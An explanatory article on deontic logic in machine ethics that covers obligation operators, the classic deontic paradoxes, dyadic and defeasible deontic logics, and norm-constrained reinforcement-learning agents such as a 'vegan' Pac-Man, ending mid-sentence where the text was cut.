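# Deontic logic and prima facie duties in machine ethics

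## What does it mean to give a machine duties in logical form?

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition, and what follows from statements about them. If a borrower ought to return a friend's car by noon, for example, then the borrower may not keep it past noon. Deontic logicians try to work out why such inferences hold and when they fail. Philosophers developed the subject to reason about human duties and laws. Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines able to take right and wrong into account, later applied it to artificial agents. They write what a machine must, may and must not do as formulas, and a program derives what those formulas imply in a given situation. Some of their programs also draw on the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that a duty such as keeping a promise binds unless a weightier duty opposes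 it.

### Behaving well and reasoning about what is right

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor, who in 2006 distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. He restated the scheme with examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007). An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine hands out the right amount and caps daily withdrawals, and a cockpit device warns the pilot when the ground is near, but neither contains a representation of honesty or safety. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and resolve conflicts between principles. Full ethical agents, of which adult humans are the main example, also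 have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Moor thought machine ethics should aim for explicit agents, because full agents were too high a goal and implicit ones too low. He conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. The difference still affects what an outsider can check. For an implicit agent such as a cash machine, an outsider can check that the mechanism cannot pay out the wrong sum. For an explicit agent, an outsider can also check which principle and which facts led to a decision. Moor expected the assessment of such justifications to be the most convincing test of a robot's ethical competence.

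Many of the systems built since then fit the scheme awkwardly. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) attached a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from formulas, to an agent that had learned to play the arcade game Pac-Man for points. The agent does not represent duties. The prover reasons explicitly about norms and restricts the moves from which the agent may choose. Neufeld and colleagues therefore present the result as an amoral agent forced to act as a moral one might in certain contexts, rather than as an artificial moral agent. They argue for keeping the two components separate partly because designers who train ethical principles into an agent have to retrain it from scratch each time they change a norm, whereas they can simply edit a separate list of rules.

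### Obligation, prohibition and permission

Three operators do most of the work in deontic logic. Op means "it is obligatory that p", Fp means "it is forbidden that p", and Pp means "it is permitted that p". Only one of them has to be basic. With obligation as the starting point, and ¬ for "not", the other two are:

- Fp = O¬p: p is forbidden if its negation is obligatory.
- Pp = ¬O¬p: p is permitted if its negation is not obligatory.

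Something is optional if neither it nor its negation is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of this scheme back to William of Ockham and Leibniz. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 paper launched the modern subject, began from permission instead. The reprinted version, *Deontic Logic* (von Wright, 1957), defines a forbidden act as one that is not permitted, and an obligatory act as one whose omission is forbidden. Smoking is "indifferent" in a smoking compartment, where a passenger may smoke and may also refrain. The relations between the operators are the same whether the definitions start from obligation or permission.

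Many duties hold only under a condition. Logicians write O(p | q) for "given q, p is obligatory", with corresponding forms for prohibition and permission.

Defining Pp as ¬O¬p makes permission only the absence of a prohibition. Von Wright accepted this view but later rejected it. In *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of the 1963 book *Norm and Action*, von Wright argued that nobody can list all possible acts, because new ones arise as skills and institutions change. For example, nobody could get drunk before people learned to make alcohol. A lawgiver who has never considered an act has neither forbidden it nor decided to allow it. Von Wright therefore distinguished weak permission from strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it, and on this account weak permission is not itself a norm. An act is strongly permitted if it is not forbidden and the authority has also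 brought it under a norm.

Machine ethics uses "strong permission" in a narrower, more technical sense, to mean an explicit rule that makes an exception to a prohibition. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), such a rule overrides the prohibition. Suppose a delivery robot is subject to the rule "do not enter the ward at night". During the day, entering is weakly permitted because the rule does not apply. If the hospital adds "in an emergency, the robot may enter the ward", the robot has a strong permission to enter during an emergency at night, even though the original rule still applies. If permission meant only the absence of a prohibition, this second rule would have no effect.

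A machine also needs a default for acts that its rules don't cover. "Whatever is not forbidden is permitted" is logically safe, but "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" can make compliance impossible. *The Analysis of Norms* points out that if the rules expressly permit neither doing a thing nor leaving it undone, the second default forbids both. A designer who wants this more cautious default has to weaken it, for instance by applying it only to doing things and always leaving the agent free to refrain.

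### Rules that oblige and rules that classify

Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms. Almost no real system of rules has only these, because their terms must be connected to things the agent can observe or do. Constitutive norms make this connection, and have the form "x counts as y in context c". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the example of shoplifting: taking an item from a shop and leaving without paying counts as stealing it, unless the person is the manager. In the philosopher John Searle's terms, this norm links a brute fact (someone left with an unpaid item) to an institutional fact (the person stole it).

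The Pac-Man experiment shows why these norms are needed. The player's character moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. After eating a special pellet, the character can also eat the ghosts, which are then "scared". Neufeld and colleagues used a "vegan" version with one regulative norm, F(eat(pacman, ghost)). But eating is not one of the player's five actions, which are moving north, south, east or west, and stopping. The norm base, the set of norms the agent is subject to, therefore also needs a rule that moving north counts as eating a ghost when the ghost is scared and within reach of the cell to the north. "Within reach" must in turn be defined by coordinates. Because the ghost may move at the same moment, the experimenters chose a cautious definition that covers any move that could reasonably end in eating it. From the prohibition on eating and the counts-as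 rule, the prover derives a prohibition on moving north.

Applying this one-sentence duty took a good deal of knowledge of the game. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives "safety" and "benevolence" as further concepts that constitutive norms can define, though their definitions would presumably be far more contestable than a distance on a grid. In 2007 Moor considered computers' lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to the whole enterprise. A rule-based machine needs that knowledge most to interpret the terms in its duties, more than for the logic of "ought".

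### Norms and constraints

An engineer can stop a machine from doing something by making it impossible, as with a speed limiter or a program that never offers the forbidden option. A norm, by contrast, can be broken and still remain in force. A driver who exceeds the speed limit is still obliged to keep to it. In symbols, a violation is Op ∧ ¬p, meaning that p is obligatory but not the case. Researchers on multi-agent systems call making violations impossible "regimentation", and contrast it with attaching a sanction to a norm that agents can still break. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) notes that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy.

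Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926. It had the consequence that A is obligatory if and only if A is the case, which means that no obligation is ever violated. *Mally's Deontic Logic* (Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari, 2026) reports that Karl Menger in 1939 and almost all later deontic logicians found this unacceptable. In the system of von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (1951), the fact that an agent performs an act implies nothing about whether the act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

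A constraint gives no guidance once the machine has breached it, because the designer assumed this would not happen. With a norm, one can record the breach, identify which rule the machine broke, and state what it ought to do next, such as apologise or repair the damage.

### Standard deontic logic

The most studied system is standard deontic logic, which grew out of von Wright's paper. Von Wright applied the operators O and P to names of acts, such as "theft" or "repaying a loan". The standard system applies them to whole sentences, so that Op reads "it ought to be the case that p". Goranko (2020), in *How deontic logic ought to be*, describes this as a shift from what one ought to do to what ought to be, and attributes it partly to the rapid growth of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, in the 1960s. The change also allows nested formulas such as OOp, "it ought to be that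 p is obligatory", which was not well formed in von Wright's system (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*).

The language is that of ordinary propositional logic ("not", "and", "or", "if … then") plus the operator O. To the usual laws of propositional logic the system adds two axioms and a rule:

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
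- **D:** Op → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its negation is not.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem of the system, so is Op.

Necessitation makes every logical truth obligatory, which sounds odd. Von Wright had refused to accept this as a law of logic, but later logicians have mostly kept it as a convenience, because it places the system among the well-understood modal logics. Together with K, necessitation yields the rule that if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op. If p → q is a theorem, necessitation gives O(p → q), and K then gives Op → Oq. Several of the paradoxes of deontic logic depend on this rule.

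Axiom D matters most for a machine with several duties, because it rules out any conflict between them. Under the axiom, it is contradictory to say that an agent ought to do p and also ought not to do p, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The argument for the axiom is rather thin. Von Wright found that neither logic nor intuition at first settled whether an act could be both obligatory and forbidden, so he appealed to ordinary language, where we seem prepared to reject such a use of the words. Another law of his 1951 system makes it logically impossible to be obliged to choose between forbidden alternatives. In a footnote, he credits Thomas Aquinas with the qualification that people can get themselves into such a position by an earlier wrong act. Von Wright also allows that one moral code may forbid what another requires, and a machine that answers to its owner,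 its manufacturer and the law is subject to more than one code.

The usual semantics for the system uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For each world, some worlds count as acceptable or ideal, meaning that everything that ought to be the case is the case there. Op is true at a world if p holds in all the worlds acceptable from it, Pp if p holds in at least one of them, and Fp if p holds in none. Each world must have at least one world acceptable from it.

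We can return to the borrowed car example, where r stands for "the car is back by noon" and f for "the battery is full". We assume that the same two worlds are acceptable from all three worlds.

| World | r: back by noon | f: battery full | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (the actual world) | no | no | no |
| w1 | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no | yes |

The formula Or is true at w0 because r holds in both w1 and w2. F¬r is true for the same reason, so keeping the car past noon is forbidden. The battery is full in w1 but not in w2, so Pf and P¬f are both true and a full battery is optional. Because r is false at w0, the borrower has violated an obligation that still holds there.

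The verdicts depend on which worlds count as acceptable. If w0 also counts, r no longer holds in every acceptable world, so the obligation to return the car disappears. If w1 does not count, a full battery becomes forbidden only because the one remaining acceptable world happens to lack one. If no worlds were acceptable, every sentence would be obligatory, including both r and ¬r, so the semantics requires at least one acceptable world. That requirement corresponds to axiom D. McNamara (2010) states in *Supplement to Deontic Logic* that the axioms prove exactly those formulas that are true at every world of every such model.

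The theory is precise, but it sorts worlds into only two classes. Returning the car ten minutes late and selling it both make a world unacceptable, and nothing in the model separates the two cases. An alternative is to rank worlds from better to worse and define obligation by the best ones. Lou Goble proved that this version also yields standard deontic logic, so the ranking adds nothing for simple obligations. It becomes useful when the logic has to cover what an agent should do after failing to do the best thing.

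### Alan Ross Anderson's reduction

In 1958 the American logician Alan Ross Anderson (no connection with Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who work in machine ethics) proposed to do without a separate operator for obligation. Smiley, in *Relative necessity* (published online in 2014), gives the idea in plain words: an obligatory action is one whose omission entails the application of a sanction. Let s stand for "a sanction is due" and □ for "necessarily". Then

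Op = □(¬p → s).

Anderson added one assumption, ¬□s, which says that a sanction can always be avoided. The rest of the logic follows from ordinary reasoning about necessity. Axiom D, for example, can now be proved instead of being justified by how people use the word "ought". If p and ¬p were both obligatory, a sanction would follow necessarily from ¬p and also from p. Since one of the two is always true, a sanction would be unavoidable, which contradicts the assumption. The proof doesn't settle whether there are real moral dilemmas, because someone who believes in them can deny that a sanction is always avoidable.

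If whatever is necessary is true, the reduction also proves a theorem that standard deontic logic does not, O(Op → p), or "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled". This is because s holds whenever p is obligatory but false, so every violation brings a sanction.

Anderson's definition may explain what obligation is or only provide a convenient way to calculate with it, depending on how s is read. If s means "someone has violated a norm", the definition is circular. If s means liability to punishment, the circularity is less obvious, but it is doubtful that an act is obligatory because omitting it would lead to punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the reduction explains obligation and notes that its formal usefulness does not depend on the answer.

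### Machines that learn

An idea close to Anderson's appears in work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, and takes an action, such as moving north. It then receives a reward, which is a number, and enters a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. One common method, Q-learning, estimates a Q-value for each pair of state and action, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its best policy afterwards. The agent corrects these estimates as it acts and receives rewards, and once trained it takes the action with the highest Q-value. In Pac-Man, a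 food pellet brings 10 points, a win 500 and eating a scared ghost 200, while each move loses 1 point, so training on the score alone encourages the agent to eat ghosts.

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can write answers, program code or plans one small piece at a time. Developers usually train it further, partly through reinforcement learning. What it has learned is stored in billions of numerical weights rather than in rules that a person could read and edit.

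To train an agent to respect norms, a designer can do nearly what Anderson did and attach a consequence to each violation. Alcaraz describes an agent that receives, along with its task reward, the number of violations it has just committed, and learns to predict both. Anderson's s is either true or false, and no benefit cancels it, whereas a penalty added to a reward is a quantity that other quantities can outweigh. If eating a ghost earned 200 points and carried a penalty of 150, a player that maximised its score would keep eating ghosts, gaining 50 points each time. Alcaraz therefore objects to systems that add moral and task rewards together, because they treat compliance as a negotiable preference when a norm makes it an obligation. The agent Alcaraz describes keeps its two predictions separate for this reason. It first rules out actions with too many expected violations, then compares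 the rest by reward.

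## Why does the simplest logic of obligation fail?

Standard deontic logic handles the borrowed car well, since a single duty applies and the borrower either meets it or doesn't. It handles badly some slightly more complex stories, called the deontic paradoxes, in which a few steps that look correct lead to a conclusion that hardly anyone would accept. Many of them are really puzzles or dilemmas, as Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) note in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, but they serve as sanity checks for any new system.

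### Posting the letter or burning it

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross (no connection with W. D. Ross) described the earliest of these puzzles in 1941, ten years before von Wright's paper. Let p stand for "the agent posts the letter" and b for "the agent burns the letter".

1. Op (premise)
2. p → (p ∨ b) (a law of propositional logic, in which ∨ means "or")
3. Op → O(p ∨ b) (from 2, because whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory)
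4. O(p ∨ b) (from 1 and 3)

Logicians call the rule behind line 3 "inheritance". An agent who burns the letter meets the obligation in line 4, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of such an agent pleading that they did at least one thing right.

One reply is that the plea does not excuse the agent. Op is still in force, the agent has broken it, and nothing in the logic lets satisfying a weaker obligation make up for breaking a stronger one. On this view, line 4 sounds wrong only because nobody who knew that the agent had to post the letter would say merely that the agent had to post it or burn it. This is a fair defence of the logic, but it would not help a program that scored actions by the number of obligations they satisfied, because the program would give burning the letter a point.

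Inheritance is also useful. Line 4 is equivalent to a prohibition on neither posting nor burning the letter, for example by leaving it in a drawer. Leaving it there is one way of not posting it, so an agent who must post it presumably must not leave it there. The same rule lets a hospital robot infer "do not enter the ward quickly" from "do not enter the ward". Without it, a designer would have to forbid every variant of a forbidden act separately.

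Sven Ove Hansson nevertheless rejects the rule. In *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics*, Hansson argues that avoiding the paradoxes means giving up the idea that "obligatory" means "true in all of some set of worlds". Hansson proposes using a preference relation instead, with the principle that whatever is better than something permitted is itself permitted. It follows that whatever is worse than something forbidden is also forbidden. Not posting the letter includes burning it, so leaving it in a drawer may well count as better than not posting it in general, in which case line 4 no longer follows. However, the logic also no longer guarantees that leaving the letter in the drawer is forbidden.

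Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox of 1958 is harder to dismiss. Suppose that Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If this means O(h ∧ r), "it ought to be that Jones helps Smith and that someone has robbed Smith", then inheritance gives O(r), "it ought to be that someone has robbed Smith". Several philosophers answer that the formula is wrong because the robbery is the condition under which Jones has a duty, not part of what the duty requires. This answer moves the difficulty to conditional obligations, where standard deontic logic is weakest.

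### Duties for when a duty has failed

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives everyday examples: if you have hurt your friend, you should apologise, and if you do not return the books by the due date, you must pay a fine. Much of law and morality consists of such obligations, including the rules on punishment, compensation and repair.

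An obligation that applies when another has been broken is easy to confuse with an exception. Hatschka and colleagues illustrate the difference with well-known rules for holiday cottages. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has broken no rule. An inland owner who puts up a white fence has followed the second rule but still broken the first. A program that treated the second rule as permission for white fences would lose the original prohibition.

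A machine needs contrary-to-duty obligations after it has broken a rule, whether through its own choice, a fault or bad luck, and when every available action would break one. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a supervisor that passes a trained agent only compliant actions or, if there are none, a set of "lesser evil" actions. They contrast it with specifications in temporal logic, the logic of "always", "next" and "until". These can describe behaviour that violates no norm, but their method for producing them has difficulty with contrary-to-duty obligations. The difficulty is understandable, because a formula that demands no violations is false from the first violation onwards, whatever the agent does next.

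### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot express even a simple case. The story has four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the formulas closest to the English are:

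1. Og
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

Axiom K turns the second formula into Og → Ot, which together with the first gives Ot. The third and fourth formulas give O¬t. It follows that Jones ought to tell the neighbours and ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules this out, so the formalisation is inconsistent, although the story is not.

"If" is written differently in the second and third formulas, so an obvious repair is to write it the same way in both. One option is to put O in front of both conditionals, so that the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t). This removes the contradiction, but the third formula now follows from the first. A conditional with a false "if" part is true, so g → (¬g → ¬t) is a law of logic, and by inheritance Og implies O(¬g → ¬t). By the same reasoning, Og implies O(¬g → t). If this were the right way to write conditional duties, Jones's duty to go would by itself imply that he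 should keep quiet if he stays at home, and also that he should announce his visit if he stays at home.

The other option puts O inside both conditionals, so that the second formula becomes g → Ot. This formula follows from the fourth because, since Jones does not go, any conditional beginning "if Jones goes" is true, including g → O¬t. Making both changes combines the two faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone now accepts that Chisholm was right, and that no combination of O with the ordinary "if … then" will represent the third sentence.

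### The gentle murderer

James Forrester's 1984 version needs only one conditional. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if Smith does murder Jones, Smith ought to do it gently. Let m stand for "Smith murders Jones" and k for "Smith murders Jones gently".

1. O¬m (premise)
2. m → Ok (premise)
3. m (premise)
4. Ok (from 2 and 3)
5. k → m (a gentle murder is a murder)
6. Om (from 4 and 5, by inheritance)

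Line 6 contradicts line 1 under axiom D, which rules out conflicting obligations. The derivation uses the fact that Smith commits the crime to derive an obligation to commit it. The cottage rules have the same form, since a white fence is a fence.

Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, starts from O(m → k) instead and derives line 2 using a further principle, that O(p → q) implies p → Oq. Standard deontic logic does not contain this principle and could not safely add it. As in the first repair of Chisholm's case, O¬m implies O(m → q) for any q, so with the added principle a single murder would make everything obligatory. Writing the second premise as m → Ok makes the principle unnecessary.

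Joaquin blames the paradox on the assumption that O applies to descriptions of actions. If O applies to imperatives instead, as Joaquin proposes, we can't infer what Smith is obliged to do from the fact that gentle murders are murders. Joaquin's counterexample to inheritance is that, even if Amanda cleans her room whenever it is dirty, an obligation for the room to be dirty would not imply an obligation for her to clean it. But inheritance applies only to conditionals that are true by logic, and this one is at best a truth about Amanda. Other philosophers blame the scope of O, the treatment of actions or the choice of possible worlds, and Joaquin finds no consensus among them.

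### When duties conflict, everything becomes obligatory

Deleting axiom D would not fix the simplest logic of obligation. Chisholm's and Forrester's derivations both end by violating that axiom, but the rest of the system cannot handle conflicting obligations either. Such a conflict arises, for example, when someone has promised one friend to attend a meeting and another friend to stay away.

1. Op (premise)
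2. O¬p (premise)
3. ¬p → (p → q) (a law of propositional logic)
4. O(p → q) (from 2 and 3, by inheritance)
5. Oq (from 1 and 4, by axiom K)

The sentence q can be anything, so two incompatible promises would oblige a person both to rob a bank and not to rob it. Logicians call this result deontic explosion. It arises because no world satisfies the duties to keep both promises, which leaves the model with no acceptable worlds.

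Deleting axiom D would therefore leave Chisholm's Jones with an obligation to do everything. It would also leave a problem called the pragmatic oddity. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story, someone has promised to help a friend on Friday and ought to apologise on Saturday if they do not. If they break the promise, the logic implies that it ought to be that they keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

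Many conflicts between obligations arise from circumstances, not logic. In Plato's dilemma, a parent has agreed to meet a friend for lunch but must also take a choking child to hospital. "I meet my friend" and "I take my child to hospital" do not contradict each other, so the two obligations are consistent in standard deontic logic, which implies an obligation to do both. If we add the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, the contradiction returns, because the parent cannot do both.

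Stopping the explosion requires weakening some rule that the derivation needs. A logician can restrict inheritance, refuse to combine two obligations into one, or adopt a logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Each of these remedies can also block harmless inferences. Suppose that the person with two incompatible promises also ought to visit Tom and, if they visit Tom, to give him a letter. They clearly ought to give Tom the letter, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all three remedies block this inference. Broersen, Gabbay, Herzig and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, consider the early systems unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning because they excluded conflicts, and they call "standard" a misnomer.

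### Ranking the worlds

The Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson gave the most influential response to the conditional cases in 1969, using dyadic deontic logic. This logic gives the operator O two places, so it can express a conditional obligation O(q|p) directly instead of building it from O and "if". It ranks worlds from better to worse, and O(q|p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. A plain obligation Oq is the special case in which the condition is trivially true, so q must hold in the best worlds overall.

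Chisholm's story needs four worlds, one for each combination of going and telling:

| World | Jones goes | Jones tells | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | 1 (best) |
| w2 | yes | no | 2 |
| w3 | no | no | 3 |
| w4 | no | yes | 4 (worst) |

Let the actual world be w3. All four sentences are then true:

- Og holds because Jones goes in w1, the best world of all.
- O(t|g) holds because w1 is the better of the two worlds in which he goes, and he tells the neighbours there.
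- O(¬t|¬g) holds because w3 is the better of the two worlds in which he stays at home, and he says nothing there.
- ¬g holds because Jones stays at home in w3.

The sentences are also independent, since we can make any one of them false and keep the other three true. Moving w3 to the top of the ranking removes the duty to go. Swapping w1 and w2 removes the duty to tell if he goes, and swapping w3 and w4 removes the duty to keep quiet if he stays. Making w1 the actual world makes only the last sentence false.

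Forrester's case needs three ranks, with no murder at the top, then a gentle murder, then a violent one. O¬m and O(k|m) are both true without contradiction, because the ranking gives no unconditional duty to murder gently. The ranking also makes O(m|m) true, "given that Smith murders Jones, Smith ought to murder Jones". *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer, 1983) lists O(p|p) among the valid formulas of a logic of this kind by the philosopher David Lewis. The formula would be absurd if the condition were a source of duties, but it is harmless if we read the condition as something taken for granted.

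The ranking solves only part of the problem. Alf Ross's paradox remains, because if the agent posts the letter in all the best worlds, the agent posts or burns it in all of them. Conflicting obligations also remain impossible, since q and ¬q cannot both hold in the best p-worlds. A designer must also decide what "best" means. Parent, in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*, distinguishes optimal from maximal worlds. An optimal world is at least as good as every other, whereas a maximal world has no world ranked above it. The two coincide if all worlds are comparable. If privacy and safety sometimes cannot be compared, there may be several maximal worlds and no optimal one. However, Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gave a complete set of axioms for the logic and proved that a mechanical procedure can decide whether any formula is valid.

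Other dyadic systems start from axioms about conditional obligation rather than a ranking, and these have proved hard to get right. José Carmo and Andrew Jones published a series of such systems between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a limited form of explosion in the latest, using exam grades A, B, C, D and F. The example assumes that if the grade is A or B it ought to be A, and that if it is C or D it ought to be C. In both situations, then, the grade ought to be "A or C". One axiom combines the two situations, so that if the grade is anything from A to D, it ought to be A or C. Under another, an obligation survives when the options narrow, as long as someone can still fulfil it. If an A is ruled out, only a C can fulfil the obligation, so a student who cannot get an A is obliged to get a C even though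 a B is available.

Ranking the grades blocks the last step, because B is the best of B, C and D. The faulty axiom carries an obligation over from a wider set of options regardless of whether the remaining way of fulfilling it is any good. Kjos-Hanssen also proved, and checked by computer, that the strongest version of the 1997 system has almost no interesting models. Apart from two trivial kinds, every model contains one forbidden world and no obligation except to avoid it.

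### Detaching a duty from its condition

Jones, at home, still wants to know whether to telephone. To answer, the logic must pass from conditional obligations to a plain one, which logicians call detachment. Two rules are available:

- **Factual detachment:** from p and O(q|p), infer Oq.
- **Deontic detachment:** from Op and O(q|p), infer Oq.

Factual detachment implies that Jones ought not to announce his visit, because he is not going, but deontic detachment implies that he ought to announce it, because he ought to go. Accepting both rules therefore brings back Chisholm's contradiction.

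Those who keep factual detachment hold that a duty for ideal circumstances does not apply once the ideal has failed. They no longer infer that Jones ought to call from the premises that he ought to go and that he ought to call if he goes. Forrester's story shows the danger of leaving factual detachment unrestricted. If Smith is going to murder Jones tomorrow but could still refrain, he is already obligated today to murder Jones gently, merely because of what he will choose to do.

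Hansson's semantics supports the other side. In the table above, Ot is true even though Jones stays at home, because he calls in the best world. His failure to go does not excuse him from the duties that depended on going. But if contrary-to-duty obligations never yield a plain duty, they cannot guide action in the one situation they are meant for. Defenders of this view therefore usually allow factual detachment when p is settled, meaning nobody can now change it.

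Loewer and Belzer build this idea into a logic with time. In their example, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and, if she buys it, to call and say she is coming. The logic ranks whole histories of the world, and at each moment Arabella ought to bring about one of the best histories she still can. While she can still buy the ticket, she ought to buy it and call. Once she has missed the chance to buy it, she ought not to call. These obligations hold at different times, so they do not conflict.

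Detachment is safe only if the settled facts also include everything relevant. Loewer and Belzer's example is the Riggs case, in which a man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under a valid will. The will was a reason to pay him, and a machine that detached a duty from the will alone would have done so. The court refused because nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing. Loewer and Belzer therefore read O(q|p) as a prima facie obligation, W. D. Ross's term for a duty that other considerations can outweigh.

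Their logic awkwardly implies that whatever is settled is obligatory. After a robot has broken a vase, it ought to be that the vase is broken. Loewer and Belzer accept this for an agent deciding what to do now, and add a second operator that evaluates an act from an earlier moment, when the agent could still have avoided it. A machine that keeps a record of its violations would need both operators. The cottage fence is also a problem for time-based solutions. The owner can pull the fence down at any moment, so its existence is never settled, and the restricted rule never requires the owner to paint it white.

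Carmo and Jones instead distinguish ideal from actual obligations, and let an agent's decisions help determine the actual ones. On this view, a person who has decided to break a promise has an ideal obligation to keep it and an actual obligation to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes duties too easy to escape, since the person can still change their mind. The objection also applies to machines. A supervisor can reasonably treat the present state of the world as settled and look for the best available action. But if it also treated the agent's predicted misconduct as settled, it would recommend that an agent expected to commit murder do so gently. The legal theorist Jaap Hage, whom Kjos-Hanssen quotes, doubts that one undivided logic can describe both what would be ideal and what someone should do in the real world.

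### Should a logic leave room for moral dilemmas?

Axiom D, and the rankings that preserve it, exclude any situation in which a person ought to do something and also ought not to do it. Whether such situations exist is a question in ethics. Heikki-Pekka Innala, writing in *Logique et Analyse*, attributes to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen the view that deontic logic should be neutral and should not rest on a thesis that rules out tenable ethical positions. If belief in real dilemmas is tenable, a logic that makes it self-contradictory is not neutral.

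The usual defence of the axiom is that standard deontic logic describes only duties all things considered, and that these never conflict. The case of the parent with the choking child supports this defence. The parent has two prima facie duties, but the emergency plainly overrides the lunch, so the parent's only duty all things considered is to go to the hospital. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reserves the word "dilemma" for conflicts in which neither obligation overrides the other.

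A better test is a person who has promised one friend to attend a meeting and, equally seriously, promised another to stay away. Someone who denies that dilemmas exist can say that the person's only remaining duty is to keep one promise or the other, but this duty demands nothing, because the person will either attend or stay away regardless. A believer in dilemmas will answer that the person wrongs one friend whichever promise is broken and owes that friend an apology, which makes sense only if the broken promise was still binding. This argument is not decisive, because a prima facie duty that is outweighed might also leave the person owing an apology.

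A machine's designer can postpone the ethical question but must still deal with conflicting instructions, because no moral theory guarantees that the codes a robot is subject to agree with one another. The robot's logic has to accept conflicting norms without concluding that everything is obligatory. Recording a conflict doesn't determine which action to take, so the designer must also add a way to decide, such as the ranking of rules that defeasible deontic logic provides, or have the machine refer the conflict to a person.

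## How does defeasible deontic logic settle a clash of rules?

In standard deontic logic, two incompatible promises, such as to attend a meeting and to stay away from it, make everything obligatory. Defeasible deontic logic avoids this by having a prover first compare the rules that apply. The prover derives an obligation only if a rule for it survives the comparison, so conflicting rules do not produce contradictory obligations.

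Donald Nute developed the underlying defeasible logic in the 1980s for reasoning about what is usually true, such as that birds fly. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) sets out a version with obligations and permissions. Neufeld and colleagues later used this version in their Pac-Man supervisor.

### Facts, rules and a ranking

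A theory in this logic has four parts:

- **Facts** are statements that the program takes as given, such as "there is an emergency".
- **Regulative rules** have an obligation as their conclusion. The rule order ⇒ O(pay) means that anyone who sends a purchase order ought to pay.
- **Constitutive rules** have a plain statement as their conclusion, and do the work of "counts as".
- **The superiority relation**, written >, records which of two conflicting rules prevails. It must not run in a circle.

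A rule's conditions can be plain statements, or obligations and permissions that the prover has already derived. Its conclusion concerns a literal, which is a simple statement or its negation.

Rules also differ in strength. Maher's *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* illustrates this with birds. "Emus are birds" is a strict rule (→), which has no exceptions. "Birds typically fly" is a defeasible rule (⇒), which holds unless a rule that is not weaker opposes it. "If an animal is heavy, it might not be able to fly" is a defeater (⇝), which stops us from concluding that a heavy animal can fly but doesn't prove that it can't. If the prover has derived a strict rule's conditions by defeasible reasoning, however, those conditions aren't certain, and an opposing rule can block the strict rule like any other.

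Defeaters let the logic express permissions. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a ban on U-turns at traffic lights, with an exception where a sign permits them. If a designer writes the exception as an ordinary regulative rule, "if there is a sign, make a U-turn", and ranks it above the ban, every driver who sees the sign is obliged to make a U-turn. A defeater removes the ban where there is a sign, without requiring anyone to turn. Governatori and colleagues also define a separate kind of rule for permissions, which behaves almost like a defeater.

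### When an obligation follows

A proof has the form of an argument in three phases. Suppose the prover is testing whether q is obligatory. It looks first for a rule in favour of q that applies, meaning that all its conditions hold. It then collects every rule for ¬q. Finally it tries to rebut each of those, either by showing that one of its conditions fails, in which case the prover discards the rule, or by finding an applicable rule for q that outranks it. More exactly, Oq follows if

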